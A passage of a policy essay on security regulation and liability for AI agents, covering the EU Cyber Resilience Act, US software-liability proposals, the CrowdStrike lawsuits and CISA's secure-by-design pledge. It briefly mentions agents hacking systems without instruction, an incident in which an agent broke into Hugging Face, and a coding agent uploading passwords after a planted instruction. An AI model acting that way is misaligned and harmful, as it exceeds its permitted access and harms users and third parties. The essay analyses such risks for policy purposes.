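Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act, under which makers of high-risk systems follow either an internal assessment procedure or one with an outside body. They argue that both procedures assume a system can be tested once and shown to stay within the assessed limits, which does not suit a system that keeps learning. They call for experiments in assessing systems that keep changing, and they want the Commission to use its power to amend the procedures before the first enforcement disputes. They also point to a draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN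 18282, which covers the monitoring of threats such as drift and would require makers to repeat the threat assessment when drift occurs.

They worry that the product changes, while Mayoral-Vilches worries that the attackers change. An agent on sale faces both problems. Regular testing against current attacks would help with both if the maker tests agents with the memory and tools that customers' copies have built up. This makes continuous conformity more attractive for agents than for cameras, although Mayoral-Vilches developed it for all kinds of products.

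Not everyone who considers the Act out of date wants more checking. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, by a cybersecurity historian, also describes the Act's assumptions as outdated and its mandates as unworkable, but it proposes a slimmer successor law that relies on AI, existing standards and practical enforcement. The historian would probably see a duty of permanent reassessment as more of the same bureaucracy.

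### Six predictions

Mayoral-Vilches commits himself to six predictions and states what would refute each one, which is unusual in writing about regulation.

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Before December 2027, benchmarks will show AI agents exploiting many more real flaws without help | Success stays flat or falls through 2027 |
| Before December 2027, guidance and enforcement will judge makers by documented priorities, not complete repairs | Guidance goes on counting patches and sets no standard for priorities |
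| Critics will argue that the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines do not suit machine-speed attacks, and will propose partly automated reporting | The deadlines operate through 2028 and nobody documents a challenge to them |
| The trigger for reporting exploited flaws will catch too much or too little, and officials will reinterpret it | The trigger works through 2028 with a stable standard |
| People will contest the one-time assessment after an attacking agent compromises compliant products that nobody had modified | Authorities treat the assessment as adequate through the Act's first review, despite documented mass attacks by agents |
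| An EU body will propose taking attackers' growing ability into account in conformity or support | All official instruments through 2028 keep conformity a one-time judgement about the product alone |

He expects officials to absorb the first three quietly and the last three to force a public reckoning.

The benchmark prediction is the safest. He cites success rates of roughly 13% and 20% on two tests, from papers published in 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the prediction is nearly settled. The prediction about priorities is still open. The Commission issued its final guidance a few weeks after his article, and the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) lists changes on minor updates and on how makers share fixes with software developers, but no standard for setting priorities.

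The deadline prediction is barely a test, because his article already documents a challenge to the deadlines. The one about the reporting trigger is better, and evidence should start to build up now that the duty applies, though it may be patchy. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), which the site updated in September, notes that the new reporting platform does not record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, although the deadlines run from that moment. By 11 September 2028, the Commission must report on how well the platform works.

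The prediction about compliant products matters most for his argument because it concerns the camera. Strictly, it cannot come true before makers start selling products under the full Act in December 2027. Even then, under the wording about authorities, he would be refuted only if agents have carried out mass attacks and the authorities still see no problem. If no such attacks happen, the prediction fails to come true, but he does not count that as a refutation.

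He also counts it as evidence that the law does not fit if officials meet the last three predictions by stretching the existing text rather than adopting new instruments. This makes it rather easy for him to be right. The Commission's remark about projected threats, for example, could already count as a small stretch. He wants legislators to introduce continuous conformity at the Act's first review, but the Commission does not have to deliver that review until 11 December 2030.

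## The view that liability should carry the load

Under a liability regime, a court decides who pays after somebody has been harmed, so nobody has to decide in advance which changes to an agent, or which new attackers, should prompt a reassessment. Supporters think companies that may have to pay for harm have a reason to monitor their agents for as long as customers use them. The idea is much older than AI agents, and most of the debate has taken place in the United States, where software companies have seldom paid for insecure products.

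### Why software makers have seldom paid

Customers usually give up most of their claims when they accept the licence. Standard terms supply the software "as is", exclude compensation for lost business and cap any other compensation, often at a year's fees. A firm that pays $30 a month for a coding agent might recover $360 if the agent wiped a database worth far more. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) observe in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* that these agreements largely leave liability with users, and American courts generally enforce them between businesses.

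People who never accepted the licence can sue in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongful harm outside contracts. But under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money, without injury or damage to other property, normally cannot recover it in tort. If an attacker steers a robot mower into a neighbour's greenhouse, the neighbour can claim for the glass. If the mower stops working and a gardening firm loses a week of jobs, the firm can probably claim only under its contract. Judges developed the rule so that businesses would settle commercial risks by agreement, and so that one mistake would not expose a company to claims from everyone who lost money as an indirect result. States apply the rule differently and allow exceptions, but most software failures cause financial losses, so it keeps many of the resulting claims out of tort.

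When a criminal exploits a flaw, the maker can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. The crime can relieve the maker of responsibility unless the maker should have foreseen it. The claimant may also struggle to show that this flaw, rather than a weak password or an earlier leak, let the attacker in. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, to steal data about tens of millions of people. Dark Reading's *Software Security*, written some months later, reported that the company had so far escaped liability for its customers' losses and intended to collect the full $15 million from its cyber insurance. A class action for negligence and breach of contract was under way.

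Agents could weaken this defence. If automated probing becomes constant, as Mayoral-Vilches expects, a maker can hardly argue that an attack was unforeseeable. And when an agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, the developer cannot blame a criminal for the harm.

### The CrowdStrike cases

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and more than eight million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $550 million, according to Gizmodo. No attacker was involved, so causation should be easier to prove than after a break-in.

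Delta sued in Georgia that October, with claims that included breach of contract, fraud and strict liability for a defective product. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of the case go ahead, and journalists disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the airline could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that the judge had thrown out the most serious allegations, including the product liability claim.

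The main surviving claim is gross negligence, which means carelessness so extreme that courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it. Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as finding this enough at an early stage, when Georgia courts read the claimant's allegations generously. The judge also let Delta pursue a claim that CrowdStrike had accessed its computers without permission. Even if Delta wins, it may not recover much. The radio station 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to limit any damages to a few million dollars, which would be about one per cent of the claimed loss.

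The case is still undecided. The two sides were exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026, according to the report's *Commitments and Contingencies* section. Airline passengers, who had accepted no licence, brought a separate class action for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed it in June 2025 because, CrowdStrike announced, a federal statute on airline deregulation bars state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers' appeal was pending when the company filed its report.

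The incident still cost CrowdStrike about $178 million over two financial years after insurance, according to its filing, on top of the concessions it offered customers. That is a real incentive to test updates, but the $178 million is less than a third of what Delta alone says it lost.

Delta's best argument depends on one faulty release that a simple test would have caught. The same argument could work against a company that swapped an agent's underlying model without testing the new one. It would be much weaker against behavioural drift, where the customer has no release to blame.

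### Why the market underpays for security

The economic case for liability starts from George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price for an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality further.

Software security can work the same way. Suppose a secure product costs $100 to make and an insecure one costs $60. Buyers would value the secure product at $120 but the insecure one at only $70, because break-ins would cost them $50 on average. If half the products are insecure and nobody can tell them apart, buyers will pay at most $95. Makers of secure products lose at least $5 on each sale and leave the market, and the price falls to $70 or less. Buyers and sellers both lose out, because each sale now creates only $10 of value instead of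 the $20 a secure product would have created.

Liability would add the cost of break-ins to the maker's costs. If makers had to compensate every loss, the insecure product would cost them $60 plus $50, or $110, compared with $100 for the secure one. This works even if buyers never learn to judge security. The Atlantic Council (2022) similarly argues that liability would address the lack of information that prevents good purchasing decisions. But if victims recover only a share *p* of their losses, the insecure product costs its maker 60 + 50*p* dollars, which reaches $100 only when *p* is 0.8. Victims would have to recover four-fifths of their losses before makers had a financial incentive to choose security, unless legal fees and damage to the company's reputation added to the insecure product's cost. Under present American law, victims probably recover far less.

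Better information would not solve the whole problem either. Attackers can use a hijacked device against strangers, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers even when they know how insecure the device is.

Unlike Akerlof's sellers, the maker of an adaptive agent may not know what it is selling, since the agent's memory and tools differ from one customer to the next. This could make liability more useful, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to find out. Bambauer and Teplinsky say that negligence lawsuits bring out information that is otherwise expensive to obtain. But a company that fears lawsuits may prefer to keep few records of what its agents do.

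### The 2023 strategy and the standard of care

The Biden administration made software liability official policy in March 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *White House Cybersecurity Strategy Stresses Software Safety*, the administration complained in its National Cybersecurity Strategy that too many companies sell products with insecure default settings or known vulnerabilities. It promised to work with Congress on a law that would make software companies liable. It also promised a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they develop and maintain their software securely. The safe harbour would draw on practices such as the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

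Many doubted that the plan would happen. Edward Amoroso, who runs a cybersecurity firm, predicted that industry would tie it up in court and called it "manna from heaven" for cybersecurity lawyers. Reporters asked BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, whether such liability was fair, and it replied that it favoured incentives for good practice. Congress has not passed a software liability law.

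The strategy would make companies responsible for the open-source components in the products they sell, and would place no responsibility on end users or on those components' developers. This answers one of the oldest objections, that liability would punish volunteers for giving their work away. It is less clear how the rule should treat a large company that gives away a powerful AI model, since the company is hardly a volunteer but may have no control over what others build with it.

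Lawyers had discussed such laws for decades. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles and found that proposals often require both bad practice by the maker and insecurity that becomes evident. Defining bad practice is harder, since no company can write perfect software. The legal test is the standard of care, the level of conduct that protects a defendant from a finding of negligence even when harm follows.

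### Competing designs

Legislators could require developers to act reasonably. Bambauer and Teplinsky think no reasonable engineer would allow a password to be written permanently into a product, for example. The shared encryption keys in the Unitree robots would easily fail that test. The standard is flexible enough to cover both a bank's software and a game, but developers cannot be sure in advance what a jury will call reasonable. Some will spend too much on precautions, and others will take too few and hope to avoid liability. A list of factors for judges to weigh, like the four fair use factors in American copyright law, could reduce the uncertainty.

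In 2023, the legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky proposed using product liability law's test for design defects instead, as Bambauer and Teplinsky describe. Under this test, a court decides whether the maker should have chosen another design, given the risks it could have known about and the feasible alternatives. The court examines the product rather than the maker's diligence, so a company could follow every industry standard, document every meeting and still lose. Sharma and Zipursky see this as an advantage because it pushes companies to look for risks that nobody has written down yet. But the test is expensive to apply. Many courts compare a product's risks with its usefulness, so the parties have to reconstruct which alternative designs existed at the time and how much they would have cost.

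Jim Dempsey of Stanford wanted to avoid that kind of trial. In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), he examined warranty, negligence, product liability and certification, and concluded that they all raise the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He thinks the existing frameworks for secure development cannot answer it because they describe how a company should work rather than what its product should be like. He would therefore set a minimum standard for the product itself, as a building code does, starting from the catalogue of common software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains under a government contract. If a product contained a weakness from the official list, its maker would have failed to meet the minimum, and the parties would not need to argue about how careful it had been.

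Above the floor, Dempsey proposes a safe harbour that depends on the company's development process. Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), a repost of a commentary on the proposal, describes three groups of vulnerabilities, from easy flaws that the vendor should have caught to hard ones that it could not reasonably have found. The safe harbour matters most for the middle group. According to Livesay's *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* (2024), Congress would pass the basic law, regulators would write the floor based on flaws that attackers routinely exploit, and technical standards would define the secure process.

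Bambauer and Teplinsky discuss adding what they call an inverse safe harbour, which would make a company automatically liable if it engaged in any of a defined set of worst practices.

The designs can lead to different results for the same accident, such as a coding agent uploading its user's saved passwords after reading an instruction planted in a stranger's project.

| Rule | What the user would have to show | How the case might go |
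|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A sensible developer would have restricted the agent's access | Experts argue about what competing companies were doing at the time |
| Defective design | A safer, affordable design existed | The user has a good chance, since a sandbox can keep an agent away from passwords |
| Floor and safe harbour | The weakness is on the official list | If it is not, the company escapes by proving that it followed the approved process |
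| Inverse safe harbour | The company engaged in a listed bad practice, such as giving the agent unrestricted access by default | The company is liable and its other precautions do not matter |

Dempsey's design becomes awkward if regulators have to decide whether to list prompt injection. If they include it, almost every agent on sale falls below the floor, as with a literal reading of the CRA's ban on known exploitable flaws. If they leave it out, the safe harbour covers agents' most typical security problem. A rule about the surrounding software would probably work better, such as one that forbids agents from reading saved passwords without the user's permission.

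The defect test looks the most suitable for agents because it can cover new risks without a new list. But under American product liability law, the product must normally have been defective when the maker sold it, so the test is tied to a date, much like the CE mark. If an agent stops asking for permission after storing notes for six months, the company can say that the agent was safe on the day of sale. The user can answer that the memory was part of the original design, and that a better design would have limited what it could change. This answer is good when the drift was foreseeable, but less convincing when the cause was a tool that the customer connected later and the company had never heard of.

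None of these standards would help much on its own, because the user would still have to overcome the licence and the economic loss rule. Legislators would need to address those too. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest that a new law could bar companies from disclaiming liability, perhaps with an exception for sophisticated customers who want to negotiate their own terms.

### Safe harbours, small firms and insurance

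Critics of certificates complain that they describe security at a past date, and a safe harbour could have the same weakness. If the law protects any company that followed a 2027 checklist, it will still protect that company in 2030, when attackers have better tools. The National Cybersecurity Strategy said that the safe harbour must evolve, but not how officials would manage that. In 2018, Ohio created a safe harbour in data breach lawsuits, based mainly on NIST standards. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi calls the wider hope that NIST can supply a simple test of reasonable care a hope for a "quick-fix solution".

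A safe harbour could stay up to date for longer if it required a continuing activity, such as testing the agent every month against current attacks. But the advantage of a safe harbour is certainty, and experts would probably argue over which attacks are "current", when the safe harbour was meant to prevent such arguments. Legislators would have to give up some certainty to keep the safe harbour up to date. Bambauer and Teplinsky mention one compromise, in which compliance would create a presumption that the company is not liable and the claimant could try to rebut it.

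They also expect a safe harbour's requirements to become a minimum standard, because companies will want its protection, and warn that they could become a maximum too. Akerlof's problem applies here as well, because a company gains little from exceeding the requirements if buyers cannot see the difference.

Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that large incumbents could lobby for expensive requirements that are not very effective, to keep new firms out. Legislators could set lighter rules for small suppliers and stricter ones for cloud providers or critical infrastructure, but this would complicate the law. Liability also gives small firms too little reason to prevent large accidents. A start-up with $2 million in assets cannot pay more than $2 million, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $2 million accident as a $200 million one. Many small companies sell agents that run on a rented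 model, and if only they were liable, the law would put most of the pressure on the companies least able to pay.

Others fear lawsuits by people who are mainly after money. In the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh says a vague regime could be used against good and bad companies alike. Pugh helped to draft a New Jersey bill that gave companies a safe harbour if their security programmes reasonably conformed to industry standards, and gave victims of data breaches no right to sue. A bill like that protects careful companies, but it also removes the threat of lawsuits that this view depends on.

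Insurers could spread the risk, but software failures are hard to insure because one failure can hit many policyholders at once. With fire insurance, a thousand houses in different cities will not burn on the same night. The CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers within hours, and a fault in a popular AI model could affect every agent that runs on it. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that most American proposals concentrate on the standard of care and neglect what happens after a court finds a company liable.

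CrowdStrike's experience is mixed evidence. Its insurance fully covered the settlements it offered to some customers, but the company describes those amounts as immaterial. The incident was probably affordable because contracts and legal doctrine left customers with most of the losses. Customers' own policies do not always pay. An insurer has told a federal court that it owes United Airlines nothing for the same outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

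A cap on damages would make the risk easier to insure, and the Atlantic Council lists one among the features a healthy regime may need. But the cap would have to be fairly high. In the earlier example, a cap that reduced average recovery below 80% would make the insecure product the cheaper one again.

Some critics agree that users should not bear the losses but reject lawsuits as the remedy. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, calls tort liability the wrong approach and would rather companies be open about how they develop their software.

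### The American push to cover agents

Legislators began to apply these ideas to AI before agents had caused any well-known break-in. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. The classification matters because American courts have often doubted whether software is a product. The bill's liability test looks closer to negligence. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that developers would be liable if their failure to exercise reasonable care led to the harm, and argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

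The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made the subject urgent. By mid-September senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. A duty that only an official enforces does not compensate anyone. If the override reached ordinary state tort law, victims could have fewer rights than before.

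Hawley put it more directly at a Senate hearing on 30 September: "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators responsible for hacking by their agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only a plan to introduce it.

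Accounts also differ on how strict the bill would be. "You break it, you pay for it" sounds like strict liability, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for that. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the most detail. It says the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

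If the Taiwanese account is right, the test for developers is mostly negligence. It would be easy to prove that a company should have known about its agent's abilities, because developers of advanced models test them for hacking skills and publish the results. The trial would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which brings back the difficulties of the standard of care. Using this test for criminal penalties raises a further problem, because "should have known" is a low threshold for sending somebody to prison.

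The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that prosecutors need some change in the law because hacking laws often require proof of intent, which suits human hackers but may be impossible to show when an agent acted on its own. He was more optimistic about existing law in civil cases, where he thought state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already apply. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke the state's computer-access law, as Liu reports. California filed its own suit in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ohm also proposed that people harmed by an agent's cyberattack should be able to sue its developer or deployer under the hacking statute, and that strict liability should apply when such an attack causes death or serious physical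 injury.

Ohm's limit makes strict liability easier to accept, because courts are used to applying it to physical harm. But the limit would also exclude most of the harm agents have done so far. Stolen data and disrupted services are mainly financial harms, and nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were reluctant. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and the White House had just obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. A week later the House Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are a sensible focus because a company whose servers a stranger's agent has broken into never signed a contract with the developer or had a chance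 to negotiate over the risk.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, rather than relying on strict liability, but the directive would have made their claims easier to prove in two ways. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. And if a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two unless the company disproved it.

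The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The revised Product Liability Directive remains and covers some of the same issues.

The European Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, in a debate about a global framework for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission for a new proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would then apply to an agent that escapes before anyone has sold it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested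 a related idea, a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, and that parts of it do not yet apply. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Opponents have a fair point about timing, since legislators cannot yet know how well the parts that do not yet apply will work. But the Act works through duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate a company whose data an agent copied.

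The split does not follow party lines exactly. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss is in the same centre-right group as Kokalari.

Reviving the 2022 text would not give van Sparrentak the strict liability that applies to phone chargers. Its disclosure orders also applied only to high-risk systems, and most commercial agents are not high-risk. For other systems, courts would have presumed causation only where the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove. A company trying to learn why somebody else's agent had entered its servers might well have met that condition, but it could not have used the directive to demand the agent's logs.

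## The view that voluntary commitments and purchasing power work better

Supporters of the American approach think makers will improve security sooner if officials agree goals with them and large customers insist on evidence of security than if everyone waits for legislators or courts. They have a point about speed, since most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) start more than five years after the Commission proposed it, and Congress has yet to pass a software liability law. CISA announced its secure-by-design campaign in April 2023, and 68 companies had signed up to specific goals by May 2024, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*.

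Makers also know their own products better than any regulator does. A database company and a coding-agent company face different attacks, and a voluntary programme can let each decide what to work on first. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, an IBM executive says that better security depends mostly on executing well rather than on inventing new interventions.

Large buyers can act without a new law by refusing to buy. For agents, contracts have an advantage over a one-time conformity assessment because they can cover what happens after the sale. A bank that renews its coding agent contract every year could require the supplier to give two months' notice before changing the underlying model and to let the bank rerun its own tests. The CRA mostly leaves out agents that customers use through a browser, but the same terms would work for them.

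The best argument concerns product design, where CISA thinks makers can eliminate entire classes of vulnerability before a product ships. Its usual example is SQL injection. If a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of a command instead of a name and make the database hand over every record. Developers can repair each such search box when somebody finds it, or they can use parametrised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

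If developers do this everywhere, attackers will find no SQL injection flaws, however many AI agents they use. This is a good reply to Mayoral-Vilches, who worries that agents will find flaws faster than makers can repair them. A statement at a late 2024 U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the campaign made a similar case, that patching is no longer enough when attackers exploit weaknesses faster than makers can fix them.

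### CISA's principles and its pledge

CISA set out three principles in guidance published with agencies from twelve other countries. Makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, which means taking responsibility for whether customers are secure in practice, not just for giving them security instructions. They should embrace radical transparency and accountability, such as by publishing unflattering information about their own flaws. They should also lead from the top, with senior executives responsible for security. The guidance also explicitly addresses makers of AI systems and models.

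According to CISA's *Secure by Design* page, products should be secure out of the box and include features such as activity logs at no extra cost. Many vendors charge for them. In the statements of support, a security chief at the software company Automox complains that vendors turn these necessities into "profit centers".

Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to work in good faith towards seven goals over one year. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, but not physical products.

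| Goal | Evidence a company could publish |
|---|---|
| More multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password | The share of users who have it switched on |
| Fewer default passwords | The number of products that still ship with a shared password |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of whole classes | An account of how it reduced at least one class during the year |
| More customers installing security patches | The share of customers on each version |
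| A vulnerability disclosure policy | A policy that lets outsiders test its products and promises not to sue those who act in good faith |
| Better CVE records, the public entries for known flaws | Entries that name the type of weakness and the affected product |
| Better evidence of intrusions | Its rules on which logs customers get and how long it keeps them |

CISA's secure-by-design pledge grew from 68 signatories to 248 in six months, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an interview with one of the campaign's leaders. The undated list in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* has 267 names.

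Signatories report their own progress. A company that makes measurable progress towards a goal should describe it publicly within a year. CISA encourages a company that makes none to explain what it tried. CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence". After six months, Cable counted about 15 reports with concrete, measurable progress, although most companies still had months left. An undated version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten companies.

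Cable told The Record that CISA wanted a civil-society organisation to assess progress, because the agency should not both bring the companies together and judge them. No such assessment seems to have appeared. Cable also did not expect to remove inactive companies from the list, because customers should be able to see which companies had signed and then published nothing. Keeping them listed is a reasonable answer to Akerlof's problem of buyers who cannot judge quality, but only if buyers check the list, and they can learn little about a product from a missing report.

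### Attestation to government buyers

The US government had a stronger tool than pledges because it buys software. From 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. CISA issued a standard form for this in 2024. A senior executive had to sign it, stating, for example, that the company protected the systems on which it built its software and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. The form was still a self-assessment, but lying on it was riskier than breaking a pledge because a deliberately false statement could be a crime.

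In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration ordered officials to write the form into federal purchasing rules and to have CISA check a sample of the statements. CISA's checks would have provided the independent verification that the pledge lacked. The Trump administration dropped the plan in June 2025. Many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

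They were right. On 23 January 2026 OMB's director withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and criticizes it for ignoring insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what evidence to demand and may keep using the form.

"Unproven" is probably fair, since nobody seems to have published evidence that the form made software safer. But Vought offers no evidence for the replacement either, and the replacement weakens the argument from purchasing power. A supplier will change its product to satisfy the whole federal government, but a small agency that buys forty licences cannot expect the same attention. Suppliers may not gain much, since Morrison Foerster expects the agency-by-agency approach to leave them more uncertain (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*,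 2026).

In the new memo, Vought tells agencies that want a software bill of materials from a cloud platform to ask for one that covers the environment in which the software runs. An agency buying a web-based agent could use such a clause, if it thought to ask, to find out which model the agent uses. A supplier might leave that information off the list the CRA requires.

Promises to a government buyer can also have legal consequences even without the form. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies equipment with security weaknesses while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. Private buyers can sue for breach of contract, although the supplier's standard terms usually limit how much they can recover.

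### The Trump administration's position

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March 2026. The seven-page strategy sets six priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). In the strategy, the administration writes that cyber defence "should not be reduced to a costly checklist" and promises to streamline regulation and "address liability".

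President Trump's cyber strategy mentions liability but does not explain whose. Since the mention appears in a passage about reducing burdens on companies, it more likely refers to protecting them from lawsuits than to making them pay for insecure products. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the 2023 Biden strategy sought more regulation and a shift of liability. The new strategy still supports secure design, calling for technologies that protect users from design through deployment, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. But Cybersecurity Dive found no details on how the government would carry out any of the strategy's six priorities.

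CISA would be the obvious agency to do this, but it has shrunk. By June 2025 it had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff (Geller, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, 2025). A year later it was preparing to hire hundreds (DiMolfetta, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*, 2026). Yet the president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, 2026). In October 2026 the agency began a year-long review of its services and focused more on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026).

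The pledge still exists, but the people who ran it have left. Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures in April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. The acting director at the time told CyberScoop that the agency's approach would evolve but its commitment to the principles would not change. Lord and Zabierek moved to a non-profit institute, and in November 2026 they launched a software safety organisation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

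### What American bodies offer for agents

Most of the government's technical work on securing agents takes place at NIST, which writes standards but cannot fine anyone. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to protect them from planted instructions and how to guard against agents that pursue the wrong goal without any attacker. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents to other software, and research into agent security and identity. Identity matters because a server that can tell an agent from its user can give the agent fewer rights.

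NIST is also developing overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and teams of agents. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, so the overlays are probably the closest thing to a binding American rule on agent security. But they would bind only the agencies, and would affect a private supplier only through its contract. In July 2026 two industry-backed non-profits updated a voluntary guide to assessing software security and expanded its coverage of AI, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CIS and SAFECode Release Secure by Design v1.1* (2026).

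After the Hugging Face break-in, the White House chose a voluntary accord instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies said they would work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text also leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

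The accord at first had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and set up internal safety monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

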